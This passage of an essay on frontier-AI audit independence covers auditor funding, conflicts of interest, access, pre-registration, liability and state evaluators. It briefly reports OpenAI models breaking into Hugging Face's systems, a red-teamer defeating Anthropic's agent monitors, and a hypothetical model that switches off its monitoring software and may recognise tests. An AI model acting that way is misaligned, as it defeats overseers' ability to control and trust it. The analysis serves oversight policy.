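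Their caution is understandable, but it conflicts with their own framework, which at AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Waiting is also risky, because a market built on client payment is harder to change once large firms depend on it. When Anthropic agreed in September to pay Accenture directly, it said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

A levy would be affordable. If an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, auditing six developers would cost $30 million, while Anthropic alone plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation capacity. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. If contributions are voluntary, a large developer can threaten to withdraw, and if an industry body runs the fund, the developers are collectively the client. The mandatory fees that support the PCAOB avoid both problems. A levy based on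 revenue would still collect little from a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which is not prioritising sales to outside customers.

Insurers can lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk, which is why fire insurers once funded Underwriters Laboratories. But some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think that insurance suits the everyday operation of AI systems better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers also lose no more than the policy limit, so they have little reason to pay for a study of a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed it. And a developer that can choose its insurer could prefer one with undemanding auditors.

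If taxpayers paid for audits, auditors would no longer depend on developers' money, but a government with its own interest in the outcome could cut their budgets.

### Other work for the same client

Accenture's other business with Anthropic shows how an AI evaluator could come under pressure from a developer. In December 2025, nine months before Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic (2025) called Accenture one of its partners in moving companies from trials to full use. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

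TÜV SÜD's "As Is" contract put the firm's income from Vale at risk. For Accenture, much of the income at risk comes instead from other companies that pay it to help them adopt Claude. A damaging report on Claude could hurt those sales even if Anthropic did nothing in response. Paying for the evaluation from a pooled fund would not remove this part of G.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and to avoid depending heavily on one client. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and staff would have to wait before moving between developers and audit firms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest. American evidence on consulting bans is weak, though KPMG's use of former inspectors supports waiting periods.

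Strict rules shrink the pool of auditors, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. They admit that the leader could be a front for the subcontractor. Having the leader personally sign the findings would help, but Makoto Namba signed B1's declarations and they were still misleading.

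### Access to information

Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees who do similar safety work. The evaluators could use internal systems, read incident reports and interview staff, and the developer would have to explain any refusal. Brundage and colleagues go further and would let an auditor draw an adverse conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors can. Hiding a bad result would then be no better for the developer than showing it.

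Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site. In AI, the evidence on this approach comes from two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's computers.

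The OpenAI investigation also showed the limits of on-site access. The evaluators could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. The incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Developers worry that on-site evaluators will see trade secrets by accident or uncover something that creates legal trouble. Supervision, separate work areas and limits on what evaluators can take away reduce the risk to trade secrets. Long stays can also make evaluators too close to the company's staff to judge its work impartially, but Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because models change so fast. Rotating evaluators would keep assessment continuous and make close relationships less likely, although new evaluators would need time to learn the company's systems.

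### Setting the criteria before the test

When B1's result was too low, TÜV SÜD lowered the minimum. An auditor who has to record the pass mark before seeing any results cannot do this unnoticed. Scientists use the same practice, called pre-registration, to stop researchers from choosing a hypothesis that fits their data. Brundage and colleagues propose it for AI audits. The auditor would specify the questions, measurements and standard for success in advance, and choose the methods instead of just confirming the developer's.

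Pre-registration prevents people from changing a standard when it's convenient, but it doesn't ensure that the original standard is good. A developer could still press for a weak pass mark at the start, when nobody knows whether it will matter. An outside body would have to set minimums, as Brazil's mining regulator eventually did.

Fixed tests can miss new dangers, and developers may train their models to pass the tests. An auditor could therefore register a core set of tests privately with an outside body and remain free to add others. If the auditor dropped a test or changed a pass mark, it would disclose and explain the change in its report. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's test material. Auditors can plant distinctive text in the material and later check whether a model has learned it.

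### When a developer drops its auditor

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a developer to find an evaluator who accepts less access. AEF-1 begins to provide such terms. Brundage and colleagues also imagine a public website listing each developer's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. Readers would see when a developer changed auditors, but not why.

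A stronger model is the American rule that makes listed companies disclose serious disagreements with a departing auditor. An AI version could also require the departing auditor to give its latest draft to an oversight body, and the next auditor to explain any conclusion that differs from that draft. Under a rule like this, anyone who later certified the B1 dam would have seen Potamos's calculations.

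Such a rule would have to cover more than dismissals, because many AI evaluators work on one model at a time and a developer can drop an evaluator by not inviting it back. Drafts may contain trade secrets, instructions for defeating a safeguard, or mistakes that the developer would have corrected. These are reasons for the oversight body to keep drafts confidential and publish only the fact that a disagreement occurred and its general subject. Even that could be unfair to a developer that changed evaluators because the work was poor, so the developer would need a right of reply.

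### Publication and grave findings

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing the risk of revealing trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI said its cuts protected confidential information. Two days after the Reuters article appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Publicity may have helped, although the negotiations were already under way.

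Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the right to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluator would state whether each removal mattered to the conclusions. When redactions are as heavy as those in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, readers would learn whether the missing material mattered but still couldn't check the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for disputed redactions.

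A right to publish is of little use if an evaluator finds something urgent ten weeks before the next report. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious or unresolved concerns go to the company's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Once these arrangements mature, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government agency if the company had failed to deal with them. The engineers who warned Samarco about Fundão were not required to report to anyone outside the company.

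A duty to report could make employees less candid in interviews, because anything they say might reach a regulator. It could also lead cautious evaluators to report every doubt, until officials stop paying attention. The duty therefore needs a high threshold. It also needs a named recipient with the power to delay a release, because otherwise a report only creates a record, although that record could matter in court later.

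### Liability, safe harbours and an "auditor of auditors"

Liability for negligent reports gives auditors a reason to be careful. In the model G > p × L, it raises L. But most AI evaluators are small, and a frontier model could cause harm worth thousands of times their assets. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who face unlimited claims may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

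Developers could also sue an auditor whose honest report reduced their sales or share price, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit could ruin a small nonprofit. Softening the report avoids the expected legal costs, so they belong in G.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised standards. The protection should be strongest against developers that sue over unwelcome findings, because this would lower G. If it also covered careless or dishonest approvals, it would lower L and make the incentive worse. The researchers also oppose blanket immunity and want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. Even without such a law, developers can promise in their contracts not to sue evaluators, suspend their accounts or retaliate in other ways.

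The same researchers propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, with power to set standards, accredit auditors, and fine them or take away their accreditation. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first. This would be a stronger check than the PCAOB's usual inspection of files, and closer to a backcheck in Gujarat. Losing accreditation would hurt even a small auditor with few assets to seize.

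The PCAOB's penalties fell sharply after the SEC replaced the PCAOB's chair, which is the strongest argument against relying on such a body. Brundage and colleagues anticipate some of this problem and propose several sources of funding and letting more than one government appoint and remove board members. Those governments would first have to agree on standards, and standards that satisfied all of them might be weak.

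### When the auditor is also an AI

Evaluators increasingly use AI agents because the records are too long for people to read. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that an auditor can then be financially independent and still share the audited system's blind spots. The paper's protocol grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3, including independence of the "principal", who controls the auditor, and of the "substrate", the technical components an AI system runs on, including its model, tools and safeguards.

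| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards and hosting as the audited system | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider or operator could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different vendor, model and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, which reveal later changes |
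| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared trained component, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from secure hardware, which make invention detectable too |

The protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the systems involved, maps who pays and controls whom, compares the technical components, grades the evidence and runs tests. A named person, never an AI, then decides the opinion, and the auditor publishes it with all three grades. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

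The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for principal, but its overall grade would be 0 if it used the audited model to read that model's own account of events. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because an adversary needs only one weakness. A captured auditor can approve anything, an auditor with the same blind spots as the model can miss the fault, and forged records can support any story.

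The problem of shared blind spots can be put in numbers. Let p₁ be the chance that the audited system misses a fault, p₂ the chance that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between their misses. Then

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If an auditor and the system it audits each miss 10% of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault depends on ρ, the correlation between their misses. The chance is 1% if their misses are independent (ρ = 0), and 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if ρ is 0.5. Out of 1,000 faults, the system misses 100. The auditor would catch 90 of those if ρ is 0, 45 if ρ is 0.5, and 9 if ρ is 0.9.

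Adding more copies of the same auditor barely helps. The number of independent opinions that n equally correlated auditors provide is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation between auditors (ρ) is 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI audits. The closest evidence is an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Auditors built on the audited model would probably be more closely correlated than judges from different families, so 0.5 may be too low.

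Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare whole audits numerically, using values they assumed. In their model, an internal team that uses a different model and secure records finds and reports at least 52% of each type of fault the audited system missed. An outside firm that uses the audited company's model family finds and reports only 9% of the faults of most types. This would suggest that changing the technology matters more than changing who employs the auditor.

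That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that an outside firm paid by the client reports 90% of the faults it finds. The Gujarat results are a reason to doubt this, because auditors hired by the plants reported only about an eighth as many particulate violations as the backchecks found. Many of those auditors may never have taken a measurement, so the ratio isn't a direct estimate of how often auditors hide what they find. But if the reporting rate were 12% instead of 90%, the protocol's best client-paid audit would report only about 10% of the hardest faults, down from 77%.

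### A disputed finding two weeks before release

Suppose that two weeks before a new model's release, an auditor runs 200 trials of it as an agent on the developer's computers, and in six of them the model switches off the software that monitors it. The developer raises three objections, any of which could be correct: the model recognised the test, no accepted standard makes 3% a failure, and last week's update has fixed the problem.

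A developer that pays its auditor can apply pressure without threatening anyone. It can offer the auditor a contract to study the problem after the release, ask for the finding to move to an appendix, or invite another firm to repeat the test. If the problem occurs in 3% of trials and the other firm runs only 20, there is a 54% chance that the firm won't see it (0.97²⁰). The developer could then truthfully say that a second evaluator had failed to reproduce the result. With 200 trials, the chance of missing the problem would be only about 0.2%.

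Suppose the auditor expects $4 million in future profit from this developer, and a harsh report would cut its chance of keeping the business from 90% to 50%. Softening the report therefore gains it G = $1.6 million on average. Because the evidence is on the developer's computers, the chance of detection, p, is only 5%. If getting caught would cost the auditor L = $10 million, the expected loss is $500,000, and softening the report leaves it $1.1 million better off on average.

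If an outside body assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee from a pool, the developer can't take the next audit away. The auditor may still fear a lawsuit or hope for other work, so suppose that G falls to $200,000 rather than zero, and that regular re-tests of saved models raise p to 20%.

| Arrangement | G | Expected loss if L is $10 million | Expected loss if L is $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
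| Developer pays, no re-tests | $1.6 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Developer pays, with re-tests | $1.6 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Assigned auditor and pooled payment, no re-tests | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.25 million |
| Assigned auditor and pooled payment, with re-tests | $0.2 million | $2 million | $1 million |

If the auditor can lose $10 million (L), either reform alone makes honesty the better choice. If a smaller auditor can lose only $5 million, re-tests alone no longer work, and assignment and pooled payment alone leave it just $50,000 better off for reporting honestly. With both reforms, it is $800,000 better off. The amounts are invented, but the pattern matters because many AI evaluators are small.

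The dispute would also go differently. The auditor would have registered a pass mark before the test, for example no more than one such case in 1,000 trials. The outside body could have a second team run at least 200 trials on the saved model while the auditor tested the updated version. If the update worked, the developer might lose a few days. If it did not, the report would include the finding and the developer's objections.

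Assigned auditors may be too cautious, because needless delays do not harm them. An auditor afraid of missing a danger might report every oddity as serious. Re-tests should therefore cover unfavourable findings as well as favourable ones, and frequent false alarms should count against an auditor's accreditation.

Whether the developer pays its auditor or has one assigned to it, an audit cannot stop a release unless somebody has the power to block it. A developer that pays its auditor might release the model with a report that mentions the problem in an appendix. A developer with an assigned auditor would have to release the model knowing that its board and perhaps a regulator had seen the finding. That would make recklessness harder to excuse afterwards, but it would protect the public only if the developer or the regulator acted in time.

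### State evaluators as an alternative

Governments could do the audits themselves, so that developers would not be paying their own auditors. Britain's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues compared evaluators, far more than the leading nonprofits. CAISI in the United States had substantially fewer resources. State evaluators can also use secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks, and Brundage and colleagues think government involvement is probably necessary at AAL-4.

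A government also has commercial interests in AI. It may want a developer to open an office, build data centres or supply models for health care and defence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that agencies buy AI for such purposes only after an audit, which would give developers a good reason to accept one. But an agency that needs the product by a deadline has a reason to want it to pass, much as a mine owner does.

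State evaluators and developers compete for the same small group of experts, and developers can usually pay more. An official who hopes to work for a developer next year may hesitate to offend it. Brundage and colleagues favour a hybrid oversight body partly because it could pay more than a government department. Higher salaries would reduce the temptation to leave, and waiting periods before officials can join a developer could reduce the remaining conflict of interest.

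Public funding does not ensure that audit results are published, either. Brundage and colleagues found that governments seldom publish their assessments of AI models, although AISI shares more than most. A government may withhold a report that would embarrass a minister or a national company, just as an auditor paid by its client may soften one to keep a contract.

State evaluation is also hard to carry out across borders. Chinese law restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and American rules limit access by countries that the government considers a threat, so neither country's evaluators could easily examine the other's unreleased models. Each country would have reason to distrust the other's certificates as well.

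State evaluators may be more useful for checking private audits than for replacing them. If six developers each had four audits a year, re-testing a random fifth of those audits would take about five re-tests a year, which an institute of AISI's size could probably manage. Officials would find it harder to hide a bad result that a private auditor had also reported, and the auditor would take a greater risk by understating a problem that a state re-test might reveal. This would work only if the institute could demand the saved models and ministers could not choose which audits to repeat.
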